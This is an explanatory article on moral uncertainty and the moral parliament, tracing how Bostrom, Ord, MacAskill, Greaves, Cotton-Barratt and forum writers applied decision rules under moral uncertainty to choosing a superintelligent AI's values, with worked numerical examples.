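# Moral uncertainty and the moral parliament in AI alignment writing

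## What are moral uncertainty and the moral parliament?

Moral uncertainty means not knowing which moral theory is correct. It differs from uncertainty about facts, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised the moral parliament as a method for deciding what to do under moral uncertainty. A person who uses it imagines a parliament whose delegates represent rival moral theories, works out how the delegates would bargain and vote, and acts on the result.

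Both ideas belong to moral philosophy, but they also drew interest from people working on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue goals that humans would endorse. Anyone who gives goals to a powerful machine makes a judgment about what is good, and philosophers still disagree about that. A designer might have the machine find the answer itself (an approach Bostrom calls indirect normativity), hedge across the candidate answers, or have representatives of those answers bargain. The moral parliament takes the bargaining approach, and the case for it rests largely on problems with hedging.

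### Two theories and one act

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) begins with Alice, who could spend £20 on a pleasant meal out or on four bed nets that protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice may know all of this and still not know whether she has a duty to give the money away, because she is unsure how much she owes to distant strangers, and more facts about bed nets would not resolve that.

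In *Moral uncertainty*, a short blog post, Bostrom (2009) described an act that adds 5 units to total happiness and lowers average happiness by 2. The act makes things better according to total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of happiness, but worse according to average utilitarianism, which ranks them by happiness per person. This can happen when someone creates a happy person who is less happy than the people already alive. If a lone inhabitant at 9 units gets a companion at 5, the total rises from 9 to 14 and the average falls from 9 to 7. The problem is what an agent should do when unsure which theory is right.

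The obvious approach is to weight each number by the agent's credence in the theory, meaning the probability she gives it. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, the act looks good when 5X is larger than 2(1 − X), where X is her credence in total utilitarianism. This happens once X passes about 29%. If a unit of the average counts as much as ten units of the total, the threshold rises to 80%. Nothing in either theory supports treating the units as equal. Philosophers call the task of putting the stakes of two theories on one scale intertheoretic comparison, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists it among the central problems of the field.

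Some philosophers, including Weatherson, Harman and Hedden, deny that moral uncertainty poses a problem to solve. They argue, with variations, that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on her beliefs about the facts, not on her doubts about morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual reply is that nobody can easily find out what the true principles are, and people have to choose anyway.

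### Kira's Dinner

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, test the rival methods on an imaginary diner, Kira. She can have pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry, and she likes the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence among four moral views. On Human Welfare, only human welfare counts. On Vertebrate Welfare, the welfare of pigs also counts, but that of clams is negligible. On Animal Welfare, the welfare of clams counts too. No Pork is a rule-based view that absolutely forbids eating pork.

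| | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Linguine with clams | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible |
| Lentil curry | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |

The simplest rule is to follow the theory with the highest credence. For Kira that is Human Welfare, so she eats the pie, although she is 60% confident that doing so is wrong. The result also depends on how one counts theories. Suppose a person has 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten variants, and 10% in egoism. Each variant gets 9%, so egoism has the highest credence and the person must act selfishly despite her 90% credence in utilitarianism.

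Kira could instead choose the option most likely to be permissible. The linguine has a 50% chance of being permissible, the pie 40% and the curry 30%, so she orders the linguine, and splitting a theory into variants no longer affects her choice. But this rule ignores how much is at stake, because it counts both a slightly less pleasant dinner and the slaughter of an animal simply as wrong.

Expected choiceworthiness takes the stakes into account. An option's choiceworthiness on a given theory is the strength of the reasons for it on that theory. The rule is to average each option's choiceworthiness across the theories, weighted by credence in each, and take the option with the highest average. It is the counterpart of expected utility, the standard rule for factual uncertainty, and MacAskill and colleagues defend a version of it in a book. Newberry and Ord think Kira would plausibly choose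 the curry under this rule, since the pie and the linguine involve serious wrongs on some of her theories and the curry does not.

The example includes no scores, so it doesn't support a formal verdict, but we can calculate when the curry would be the better choice. If the three welfare theories are put on one scale, and linguine and curry are equally good on No Pork, then by switching from linguine to curry Kira loses a little pleasure on theories that together hold 80% of her credence, and spares the clams on a theory that holds 10%. The curry comes out ahead only if the harm to the clams is more than eight times the pleasure she gives up.

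### When an improbable theory takes over

A drawback of sensitivity to stakes is what philosophers call fanaticism, in which a theory with very little credence dominates a decision because its stakes are enormous. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which the lie scores +9.99, and 1% in an absolutist theory on which any lie is infinitely wrong. One percent of minus infinity is still minus infinity, so Doug must let ten people die, and this would be true even if his credence in absolutism were one in a billion.

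Doug should also have a little credence in a theory on which *failing* to save the ten is infinitely wrong, so keeping quiet averages out at minus infinity too. For any option he faces, he should give some credence to a theory on which it is infinitely wrong and some to a theory on which it is infinitely right. The average then has no defined value, so he can't use the rule to choose. The problem also arises without infinities. Newberry and Ord imagine a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human being. Under the rule, that theory could determine much of how a person lives even if she thinks it almost certainly false.

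MacAskill and colleagues reply that the standard rule for decisions under factual uncertainty has the same problem with tiny chances of infinite goods, such as a heaven open only to churchgoers, so a solution for one will probably work for the other. They seem right about the source of the problem, but expected choiceworthiness still needs a solution, and they concede that nobody has found a wholly satisfactory one.

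### Seats, bargaining and a fake lottery

In a moral parliament, each theory gets delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. With 100 seats, Kira would give 40 to Human Welfare, 30 to Vertebrate Welfare, 10 to Animal Welfare and 20 to No Pork. The delegates then bargain. They may trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. At the end, each delegate casts one vote for one option.

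With an ordinary vote, the delegates of any theory with more than half the seats could ignore the rest. To prevent this, Bostrom proposed in 2009 that the delegates act as if a lottery will decide the matter, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, so 30 votes out of 100 would mean a 30% chance. Unknown to the delegates, the option with the most votes always wins.

In a made-up moral parliament, one theory has 60 seats and another has 40. Each column uses its own theory's scale.

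| Option | First theory (60 seats) | Second theory (40 seats) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 6 |

If the delegates knew that the largest vote would win, the 60 would vote for A without negotiating. Because they believe in the lottery, they see a 40% risk of B, which lowers their expected score to 6.4. The other 40 delegates expect 4.6. If those 40 all switched to C in exchange for 40 of the 60 doing the same, the lottery would give C an 80% chance and A a 20% chance, which is worth 6.8 to the larger group and 5 to the smaller one. Both groups gain, so they make the deal, and the agent does C because it gets 80 votes. The minority has bargaining power because each of its votes changes the odds, and the majority will give something up to remove an option it strongly opposes from the lottery.

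Nobody compared a score in one column with a score in the other. If the two columns shared a scale, expected choiceworthiness would favor A, which averages 6.4, over C, which averages 6. Newberry and Ord use a diagram to make the general point that averaging tends to select extreme options and reaches a compromise only within a narrow range of credences. In this example, C has the highest average only when credence in the first theory is between about 44% and 56%.

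Actually running the lottery would be a mistake, since an option that nearly every delegate rejected might win. Members of a real parliament would realize after a few votes that no lottery was being held, but one can stipulate that imaginary delegates never do. The pretence protects smaller blocs only through bargaining, so when the delegates have nothing to trade and no compromise to propose, the largest bloc gets its way.

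That limit matters for Kira. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to choose the curry as well, because 60 delegates strongly oppose the pie, ten strongly oppose the linguine, and nobody strongly opposes the curry. But the curry is also the dish that the 40 Human Welfare delegates like least, and if dinner is the only item of business, it is hard to see what the ten could offer them. The argument is stronger if the parliament has other matters to decide, because the Human Welfare delegates could then accept a slightly duller meal in exchange for votes on a question that matters more to human welfare.

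### What fixed seats achieve

The parliament needs no intertheoretic comparisons because a theory's number of delegates depends only on credence. Nobody has to say whether breaking an absolute ban on pork is worse than a given amount of animal suffering, since the two are never added together. A theory also gets no extra delegates when it treats a decision as high-stakes. In Doug's parliament, 99 delegates would favour the lie and one would oppose it, so the lie would win.

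Delegates for a theory with low credence can still win on some questions by conceding others. Bostrom illustrated this with an agent who has 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. She might live selfishly except that she donates part of her income to research on existential risks, because this matters greatly to the utilitarian delegates and is only a modest expense to the egoists.

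How well bargaining resists fanaticism depends on the details. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019), Greaves and Cotton-Barratt modelled moral theories as bargainers, using a formula from economics called the Nash solution. They found this approach somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than expected choiceworthiness, though not immune.

### Choices that go in a circle

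The main cost of the parliament is that its decisions may not fit together. Suppose an agent divides her credence equally among three theories, with these rankings:

| Option | First theory | Second theory | Third theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Worst | Second |
| B | Second | Best | Worst |
| C | Worst | Second | Best |

Two thirds of the delegates may vote for A over B, two thirds for B over C, and two thirds for C over A. Newberry and Ord consider this intransitivity a major theoretical defect, which arises from a well-known paradox of majority voting. An agent who settles questions one by one may also make a series of choices that is worse, on every theory she finds plausible, than another series she could have chosen.

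Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example of how such waste comes about. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a charitable budget either to preventing human extinction or to helping homeless people. Half her credence is in total utilitarianism, on which killing the one is slightly better and the extinction work is much better. The other half is in common-sense morality, on which helping the homeless is slightly better and killing is much worse. If she considers the choices separately, each is a tie, and under their formula she should flip a coin for each. But if she considers them together, she can strike an easy bargain by letting the two die and funding the extinction work. On a scale from −10 to +10, this combination scores +9 on both theories, while two coin flips average 0.

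Bundling decisions therefore helps. If the delegates settled every choice of a lifetime in a single vote, the cycles and wasted bargains would disappear. This is impossible in practice because the delegates would have to think through every option the agent might ever face, and Newberry and Ord accept that such a vote would offer little or no guidance. They prefer to convene the parliament for reasonably well-defined questions with real moral stakes and to tolerate some inconsistency. They also doubt that a rival method could do much better. Nick Beckstead showed in 2013 that, under uncertainty about facts, every approach is either reckless about small chances of huge payoffs, too timid about them, or intransitive, so intransitivity is hard to avoid for a method that rejects fanaticism.

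### A sketch for fifteen years

Bostrom first suggested the parliament in 2006 and developed it with Ord. The blog post of 1 January 2009 presented it in a few paragraphs as a metaphor, "a bit under-determined". In a follow-up comment, Bostrom called it "far from a complete formal model". He and Ord wanted to rule out blackmail among the delegates but had not fully specified how, and they had no rule for setting the agenda. A 2014 thread on the forum LessWrong, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, reproduces the comment.

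Ten years after the 2009 post, there was still little else to read about the parliament. When the forum user richard_ngo (2019) asked for papers on the idea in *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, he found that people cited the post itself most often. Newberry and Ord published the first formal account in 2021, but they still describe the parliament as a family of possible solutions, because voting rules differ and each has known defects. They remark that completing the specification may be roughly as hard as working out the ideal form of government. Most of the alignment writers who took up the parliament did so before this account was published, with only the 2009 sketch to work from.

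## How did Bostrom propose to choose an AI's values when nobody knows the right ones?

Five years after sketching the parliament in his blog post, Bostrom published *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that would far surpass human intelligence. In chapter 13 he supposes that engineers can give such a machine any final goal, and asks which one they should choose. The choice might be irreversible, because a machine with a big enough lead over its rivals could control what happens to every galaxy within reach, and its goal would then determine the whole future.

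Bostrom's main proposal was to have the AI find the right values itself. He later added a fallback in case that proved too hard to program.

### The case against picking a theory

Bostrom starts from the fact that philosophers disagree about ethics. In a 2009 survey of professional philosophers, 25.9% accepted or leaned toward deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules, 23.6% favored consequentialism, which judges them by their results, and 18.2% favored virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Bostrom reasons that most philosophers must be wrong, since no theory has majority support.

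Bostrom finds a second reason for doubt in history. Medieval Europeans considered it respectable entertainment to watch a political prisoner being tortured to death, sixteenth-century Parisians burned cats for fun, and law and custom supported slavery in the American South until about 150 years ago. People today probably have some gravely mistaken moral beliefs too. If they based an AI's permanent goal on their current convictions, they would lock in those errors and prevent any later moral progress.

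Even a designer who knew the correct moral theory would have to fill in its details. If the theory were hedonism, which holds that only pleasure is good and only pain is bad, she would have to decide whether some pleasures count for more than others, how to weigh intensity against duration, whether two exact copies of a happy brain state contain twice the pleasure of one, and how to add up pleasure over an infinite population. If she had a 25% chance of picking the right theory and an independent 80% chance of getting each of seven such details right, she would have about a 5% chance of getting everything right.

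Bostrom thinks that a single wrong answer could be catastrophic, but later in the chapter he worries less about errors, provided that the AI is sound enough to notice and repair its own failings. If programmers write a wrong theory directly into the AI's goal, the AI won't correct the mistake, because it has no reason to stop maximizing the wrong thing.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2015), in *Ethical guidelines for a superintelligence*, disputes Bostrom's view that ethical behavior is especially hard to implement in an AI. But Bostrom's argument in chapter 13 is based on our ignorance of the right values and assumes we could implement the values we chose, so it would hold even if Davis were right.

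### Asking the AI to find the answer

Under indirect normativity, the designer writes down an abstract condition that the right values must meet. The AI works out which values meet it and acts on its best current estimate. Bostrom defends this with his principle of epistemic deference: a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours on most topics, so we should defer to it where we can. People would build such a machine to find the best means to their ends anyway, and he wants it to help choose the ends as well.

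Bostrom's main example is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI carry out what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster", had grown up further together, and were more like the people we want to be. The AI would act on those wishes only if it could predict them with fairly high confidence and found broad agreement among them. It would need less agreement to prevent a specific outcome than to steer the world toward a particular idea of the good. The rules for extrapolating also depend on people's wishes. For example, an alcoholic who wants a drink may also want not to want it, and could prefer that the AI ignore the craving.

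Bostrom argues that the AI need not blend everyone's values, which could be as unappetizing as a blend of everyone's favorite dishes. People who disagree about dinner can still agree that food shouldn't be poisonous, so the AI could prevent poisoning and leave the cooking to them. The AI also doesn't need a complete account of humanity's wishes before it starts. One can already guess that people would choose rich and happy lives over sitting on stools in a dark room in pain.

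Rival groups might also accept CEV more readily than a compromise. Bostrom imagines a member of the Afghan Taliban and a member of the Swedish Humanist Association. Neither would be thrilled by a deal that let girls attend school only up to ninth grade, but both might accept CEV, because each is convinced that better-informed and less prejudiced people would come to share his or her view. Delegates in a moral parliament accept less than they want because they fear losing, whereas these two would accept CEV because they expect to win outright, and at least one of them is mistaken. Bostrom recognizes that if the factions could preview what the AI would do, the side that was going to lose might withdraw its support.

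The proposal leaves much open, including whose wishes count. Bostrom considers starting with all living adults and letting their extrapolated wishes decide whether to add anyone else, such as animals or digital minds. He notes that if the AI acts only on broad agreement, an ungenerous minority might block protection for everyone outside the original group. CEV is also hard to build. Yudkowsky, in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, presents it as a target for people who are "extremely confident" that they can align an AI on complicated goals.

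### Doing what is right

Humanity's idealized wishes might still be bad, so Bostrom considers a second goal, "moral rightness", under which the AI uses its own intelligence to find out what is morally right and then does it. The designer no longer has to decide whose wishes to include or how much agreement to require. But the goal assumes that some moral truths hold independently of anyone's attitudes. Bostrom suggests that the AI could be instructed to switch to CEV or shut itself down if it finds it sufficiently probable that no such truths exist.

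An AI with this goal would still face moral uncertainty, since it would have to act before finishing its inquiry. In an endnote, Bostrom rejects both always following the most probable theory and always choosing the act most likely to be right, because the severity of a wrong seems to matter too. He refers readers to his 2009 blog post for ideas on how to weigh severity, though he doesn't mention the parliament itself in the note. An AI using indirect normativity would therefore still need a method for deciding under moral uncertainty while it searched for the right theory.

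In *Superintelligence 24*, a post in a weekly LessWrong reading group, KatjaGrace (2015) doubts that morality needs separate treatment. She argues that if people care about objective morality, an AI that follows CEV will investigate it for them. But this works only to the extent that their idealized selves would care, and the case for moral rightness rests on the possibility that they would not.

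A more basic drawback of moral rightness is that the right act might be terrible for us. Bostrom tries to soften this with a third goal, "moral permissibility", under which the AI takes whichever morally permissible act humanity's CEV would prefer. It shuts down in a controlled way if the instruction turns out to have no clear meaning, if there are no moral facts, or if its makers acted wrongly in creating it. How much moral permissibility helps depends on the AI's credences in the various moral theories. The AI has plenty of room to follow human wishes if it believes that morality consists of a few basic prohibitions, but little or none if it believes that only the best act is permissible.

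### One galaxy in a hundred billion

To show what could go wrong, Bostrom supposes that hedonistic consequentialism is true and that the AI knows it. On this theory, an act is permissible only if no other available act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might then convert the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Simulating human brains is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so everyone would probably die. This could happen under the moral permissibility proposal as well as the moral rightness proposal, because the theory permits only acts that achieve the maximum.

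Bostrom would rather have the AI convert everything except the Milky Way, where humans and other animals could flourish for billions of years. The AI would still use about a hundred billion other galaxies to produce pleasure. If each galaxy can hold the same amount, sparing the Milky Way reduces the total by about one part in a hundred billion. Bostrom grants that anyone who prefers this option does not put moral permissibility above everything else, but he thinks this preference is consistent with "placing great weight on morality".

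The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, rejects that last claim. He imagines Bostrom writing the final line of code and choosing between the two worlds. The other galaxies are the same either way, so Häggström considers them irrelevant to the decision. Inside the Milky Way, Bostrom might be choosing 10^24 thriving beings over 10^45 even happier ones. If the theory is true, that would be by far the most immoral act anyone on Earth had ever committed. Häggström suggests that excusing it by pointing to the fraction may be like excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. He admits that he shares Bostrom's preference and doesn't know what he would do, but he objects to describing the preference as giving morality great weight.

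In KatjaGrace's reading group, the commenter diegocaleiro was "mildly shocked" by this, arguing that people who had built a safe AI and filled more than 99.9% of the universe with moral good could surely keep their own galaxy. One reason was that the AI might remain uncertain about morality even after long thought. Another was that the universe might be infinite, in which case a finite amount of extra good would make no difference. People might also be more likely to build the AI correctly if their descendants would let them use some of the galaxy's resources for themselves. Another commenter, LawrenceC, objected that if the point about infinity worked, no finite action would matter.

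LawrenceC's objection seems right, since if keeping the galaxy is acceptable because every finite good is irrelevant, then destroying it is acceptable too. The appeal to moral uncertainty is better, but it changes Bostrom's case, in which the AI knows which moral theory is true. In the original case, Häggström has the stronger position, because hedonistic consequentialism is concerned with the amount of pleasure, and the amount lost is enormous no matter how small a fraction of the total it is.

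The remaining reason, about cooperation, resembles a point Bostrom makes in the chapter. A proposal that demands everything may never be carried out, so it can be morally better to promote a slightly less ambitious one. If keeping one galaxy gives up a hundred-billionth of the value, a promise to keep it is worth making once it raises the chance of success by more than about one part in a hundred billion. Even a strict hedonist should make that promise in advance, but the cooperation argument gives her no reason to honor it at the last line of code, where Häggström places the choice.

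### Mixing the candidates

All of these goals require the AI to grasp concepts that nobody knew how to program in 2014. That December, Bostrom (2014) looked for something easier in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*. Most of the paper describes a scheme for "acausal trade", in which the AI would give distant alien AIs some influence over its actions in return for small favors, without any communication between them. In the final part, he argues more generally for utility diversification. He proposes that designers who can't agree on one definition of what they value, or on one way of loading it into an AI, combine the leading candidates in a single utility function, a "utility mixture".

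He compares this to the choice of a prior, the set of probabilities that an AI assigns to hypotheses before it has any evidence. A designer could pick one elegant prior, but it might give zero probability to a true hypothesis, such as that no computer could simulate the universe. No amount of evidence can raise a probability from zero. A mixture of many priors gives each hypothesis at least a small probability, which evidence can then raise. If the true hypothesis starts at 1%, and the AI then sees evidence a million times more likely if it is true than if it is false, its probability rises to about 99.99%. Using a mixture does little harm, because a superintelligence is good at gathering evidence.

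The analogy is imperfect because evidence shifts probability away from the false hypotheses in a mixed prior, but nothing comparable happens to a mixed utility function. If one component is worthless, the AI will keep pursuing it forever. Bostrom argues that this waste is tolerable because many human values are "resource-satiable", meaning that limited resources can satisfy them almost completely. If the AI has billions of galaxies, giving human values some weight therefore matters more than excluding all other values.

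One formula in the paper shows how little weight might be enough. Leaving out a tiny term that matters only in special cases, it is

U = U₁ × (1 + γU₂),

where U₁ is the main component and is not negative, U₂ is a second component that runs from 0 to 1, and γ sets how much the second one counts. Suppose that an attempt to program CEV goes wrong and U₁ ends up counting paperclips, one unit for each galaxy turned into them. Let U₂ measure how well humans are doing, let it reach 1 once they have a galaxy to themselves, and set γ at 0.1. If the AI takes all of its 100 billion galaxies for paperclips, U is 100 billion. If it leaves one for humans, U is almost 110 billion. The AI would give up as many as nine billion galaxies for this if it had to, and even with γ at one billionth it would give up about a hundred. Most of the universe still becomes paperclips, but humans get what Bostrom wanted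 for them in the Milky Way example.

This assumes that somebody has defined U₂ correctly. Bostrom says that designers should first do their best to specify each candidate, and that diversification is not a way to specify difficult concepts. He also warns against adding any component that might contain evil or anti-human values. If every component is at worst neutral, he argues, the designers risk only diluting the good somewhat.

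But moral theories may differ on which components are neutral. In the reading group, the commenter skeptical_lurker pointed out that some moralities can't coexist even in separate galaxies. Under one morality, a noble struggle might be valuable even if it involves more suffering than happiness. A negative utilitarian, who aims to reduce suffering, would consider a galaxy full of such struggle a great evil wherever it is. Diversification is safest for values that don't depend on what happens elsewhere.

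### Ducks and insatiable values

Under some moral theories, more resources are always better. A total utilitarian thinks one more happy mind adds as much to a population of ten billion as to a population of ten, so a share of the universe gives her only that share of what she wants. Bostrom makes a weaker case for mixing when theories like this are involved. He appeals loosely to the idea of a fair agreement among different values and observes that a single physical structure can sometimes satisfy two values at once.

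Bostrom gives the example of a world whose value depends on how many "duck-like" things it contains, when nobody knows whether "duck-like" means walking like a duck or quacking like one. To add some numbers, suppose the AI can make 100 things that walk like a duck, 100 that quack like one, or 80 that do both.

| Plan | Value if walking counts | Value if quacking counts | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
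| 100 walkers | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 50 walkers and 50 quackers | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 that do both | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Choosing one definition at random gives an even chance of 100 or nothing. Dividing the resources removes the risk but leaves the average at 50. The average improves only when the AI builds things that both walk and quack. An AI will build these if its utility function gives one point for each walker and one for each quacker, because that plan scores 160 points and the others score 100.

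The gain depends on how well the two properties combine. If the AI could make only 40 things that did both, they would score 80 points, and it would drop them. If it could make 101 walkers with the resources needed for 100 quackers, it would make only walkers, even though the designers gave quacking half of their credence. When values can never be fully satisfied, an AI maximizing a simple sum puts everything into whichever component takes the fewest resources to increase, unless it can serve several at once. The case is therefore weaker for these values than for values that need only a galaxy.

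Bostrom calls a third approach to the ducks better still. The designer could assign utility to whatever "duck-like" really means and leave the AI to work out the meaning. If the AI succeeded, it would make 100 things of the right kind. This is indirect normativity again, and Bostrom prefers it to the mixture, which he offers as a fallback in case indirect normativity proves too difficult. He adds that designers with several plausible versions of indirect normativity could combine them all in one mixture.

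### A mixture needs a common scale

A utility mixture is a weighted combination of candidates, so it has the difficulty that the moral parliament avoids. If the designer of the duck AI measures quacking in flocks of ten, the value of quacking hasn't changed, but 80 things that both walk and quack now score only 88 points, 80 for walking and 8 for quacking. A hundred things that only walk score 100, so the AI builds those and ignores quacking.

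In a parliament with 50 delegates for each definition, changing the unit doesn't change the deal, because each side compares only its own prospects. The walking delegates face an even chance of 100 or nothing and would gladly accept a guaranteed 80. The quacking delegates face an even chance of ten flocks or none and would accept a guaranteed eight.

Bostrom's formula is less sensitive to scale than a plain sum, since multiplying U₁ by ten changes none of the AI's choices. But the scale of U₂ still matters a great deal. Bostrom warns that U₂ will have practically no influence if the AI's options can change it only within a minuscule range. In the paperclip example, this would happen if U₂ measured the *share* of galaxies in which humans flourish. Leaving humans one galaxy would then raise U₂ by only a hundred-billionth, which is worth a tenth of a galaxy to the AI at the same weight of 0.1.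 The AI would have to give up a whole galaxy to do this, so it would leave humans nothing.

A designer could rescale every component so that its worst attainable outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1. But that requires a further choice about how to compare theories, which the theories don't determine. The designer also may not know what outcomes a superintelligence will be able to attain.

The weights need justifying too. When skeptical_lurker suggested averaging the versions of CEV that differ over whose wishes count, the commenter RomeoStevens replied that the right weights were no more obvious than the right version, so averaging only replaced uncertainty about versions with uncertainty about weights. Skeptical_lurker agreed, but thought people would find it easier to compromise on weights. A parliament has the same problem, because somebody has to decide how much credence each theory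 deserves before allocating seats. But averaging gives the AI a single consistent ranking of outcomes, so it can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as a parliament can.

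## What did forum writers find when they examined the parliament?

In 2014, a LessWrong post invited readers to work out the parliament's missing details together in the comments, in small steps. The open questions included what kinds of negotiation the delegates could conduct and whether the method was better than its rivals. Another was what would happen if delegates blackmailed one another or fell into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does.

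The thread didn't produce a finished model, but it raised most of the problems that later writers worked on. One is specific to AI, and participants in two Boston workshops had tried and failed to solve it. Suppose an AI governed by the votes of several value systems is designing a more powerful successor. A majority could vote for a successor that leaves out the minority. If three value systems hold 40, 35 and 25 seats, the larger two can drop the smallest. The one with 40 seats then has a majority of the remaining 75 and can drop the one with 35.

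Another commenter had co-written a paper that put a parliament inside a version of coherent extrapolated volition for one person. A computer would simulate versions of that person who had developed along different paths, and some of them would vote and trade in a parliament. Bargaining would settle disagreements among these idealized selves, whereas Yudkowsky's proposal for humanity relies on finding broad agreement.

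### Averaging without delegates

One commenter wanted to drop the parliament metaphor. Instead, the agent would score the available actions under each theory, normalize the scores somehow, and choose the action with the highest average, weighted by credence. This is expected choiceworthiness with a rescaling rule in place of a real comparison between theories.

An example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt shows what can go wrong. Abdullah is choosing among grant applications, and we assume he divides his credence equally between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. The last two columns give the average when each theory's worst available option scores 0 and its best scores 1.

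| Application | All animals | Humans only | Average without the rat research | Average with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 | – | 0 |

Abdullah would never fund the rat research, but when that application arrives, his grant goes to cash instead of disease eradication. The new application stretches the first theory's scale so far that the differences among the other three applications hardly count. He can avoid this if, before rescaling, he discards any option that another option beats on every theory, though not every distracting option is so easy to spot.

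Another commenter pointed to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. It seems reasonable to require that a voting rule never choose B when every voter prefers A to B, and that adding a losing option never change the winner. Arrow showed that if a voting rule meets both conditions and has no random element, it always follows one particular voter. The theorem doesn't rule out a moral parliament, but whoever designs one has to decide which condition to relax.

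### A formula for the bargain

A further suggestion in the thread was to replace voting with the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash devised to predict the deal that two rational people would make. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt worked out this version in their 2019 paper. For two theories, the agent picks the option that maximizes

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂,

where u is an option's score on a theory, d is the score of whatever would happen without an agreement, and p is the agent's credence in the theory. Each bracket is a theory's gain from the deal, and the credence is its exponent. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by ten doesn't change the winner, because the product rises by the same factor for every option. Splitting a theory into two identical copies makes no difference either, because the exponents add up.

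Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe a donor, Jane, choosing between deworming pills for distant children and local soup kitchens. She has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar does five times as much good when spent on deworming, and 40% in a theory on which soup kitchens do five times as much good. If she spends d percent of her money on deworming and the rest on soup kitchens, the score is 100 + 4d on the first theory and 500 − 4d on the second. The average, weighted by credence, is 260 + 0.8d, which is highest when she gives everything to deworming.

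For the bargain, let the no-agreement score be the worst that each theory could get, which is 100 for both.

| Share for deworming | Average score | Bargaining product |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 260 | 0 |
| 50% | 300 | 200 |
| 60% | 308 | 204 |
| 80% | 324 | 184 |
| 100% | 340 | 0 |

Bargaining gives 60% to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens, in line with her credences. The product is zero whenever either theory gains nothing, so the larger bloc can't take the whole budget. Under the average, if each dollar has constant returns, a slight advantage for one cause is enough to send it everything.

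Many people would find the 60/40 split attractive, and Kaczmarek and colleagues built their own theory around it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt were less impressed, because the formula works with expected scores and so treats the split as no better than tossing a weighted coin that sends the whole budget to deworming with 60% probability and to soup kitchens otherwise. They doubt that people who want to divide their donations would be equally happy with the coin toss. The objection seems fair, because if people like splitting because both causes get some money, the formula recommends the right division for a different reason.

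They were also troubled that the answer can change when an agent bargains over two choices together instead of separately, as Jenny's case showed. In 2019 they tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. In the 2024 journal version, they softened this judgment, concluding that bargaining was neither obviously better nor clearly worse.

Kaczmarek and colleagues answer the problem about separate choices by saying that an agent's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily settle both her questions at once, so she should bargain over both together, but nobody can settle a whole lifetime of choices at once. This gives a reason to limit which choices are bargained over together, although what a person can decide on is vague.

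### What happens without a deal

Someone has to stipulate what happens if the parliament's imaginary delegates fail to agree, whereas two people bargaining over a house face a real outcome if their talks fail. The stipulated outcome can matter more than the credences do.

If Jane gives nothing away without a deal, which scores 0 on both theories, the best division gives 65% to deworming. But suppose the money will go to the soup kitchens unless she intervenes, and she lets that happen if the delegates don't agree. The soup-kitchen delegates then have everything they want and will refuse any change, so soup kitchens get the entire budget even though Jane has 60% credence in the other theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt considered several candidates for the no-agreement outcome, including the worst score on each theory, a lottery among the theories, and doing nothing, but found no compelling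 reason to choose one over the others.

Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest treating the delegates as traders in a market. Each owns a share of the agent's money in proportion to the agent's credence in that delegate's theory and can spend it freely, so without a deal Jane's money divides 60/40. The delegates sign a contract only if all of them prefer it to spending their shares separately.

This arrangement also offers an answer to the 2014 question about prisoner's dilemmas. Suppose Jane now divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, on which creating anyone is gravely wrong. She could fund a fertility program, a contraception program or malaria nets. If all her money went to one cause, each side would score its favored program at 10, the opposing program at −10 and the nets at 3. These are the results when each side controls half the money, with the utilitarian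 score first:

| | Anti-natalist funds contraception | Anti-natalist funds nets |
|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian funds fertility** | 0, 0 | 6.5, −3.5 |
| **Utilitarian funds nets** | −3.5, 6.5 | 3, 3 |

Each delegate does better by funding her own program whatever the other does, so their spending cancels out unless a binding contract commits them to buying nets. Since the delegates are imaginary, Jane can stipulate that they keep their promises.

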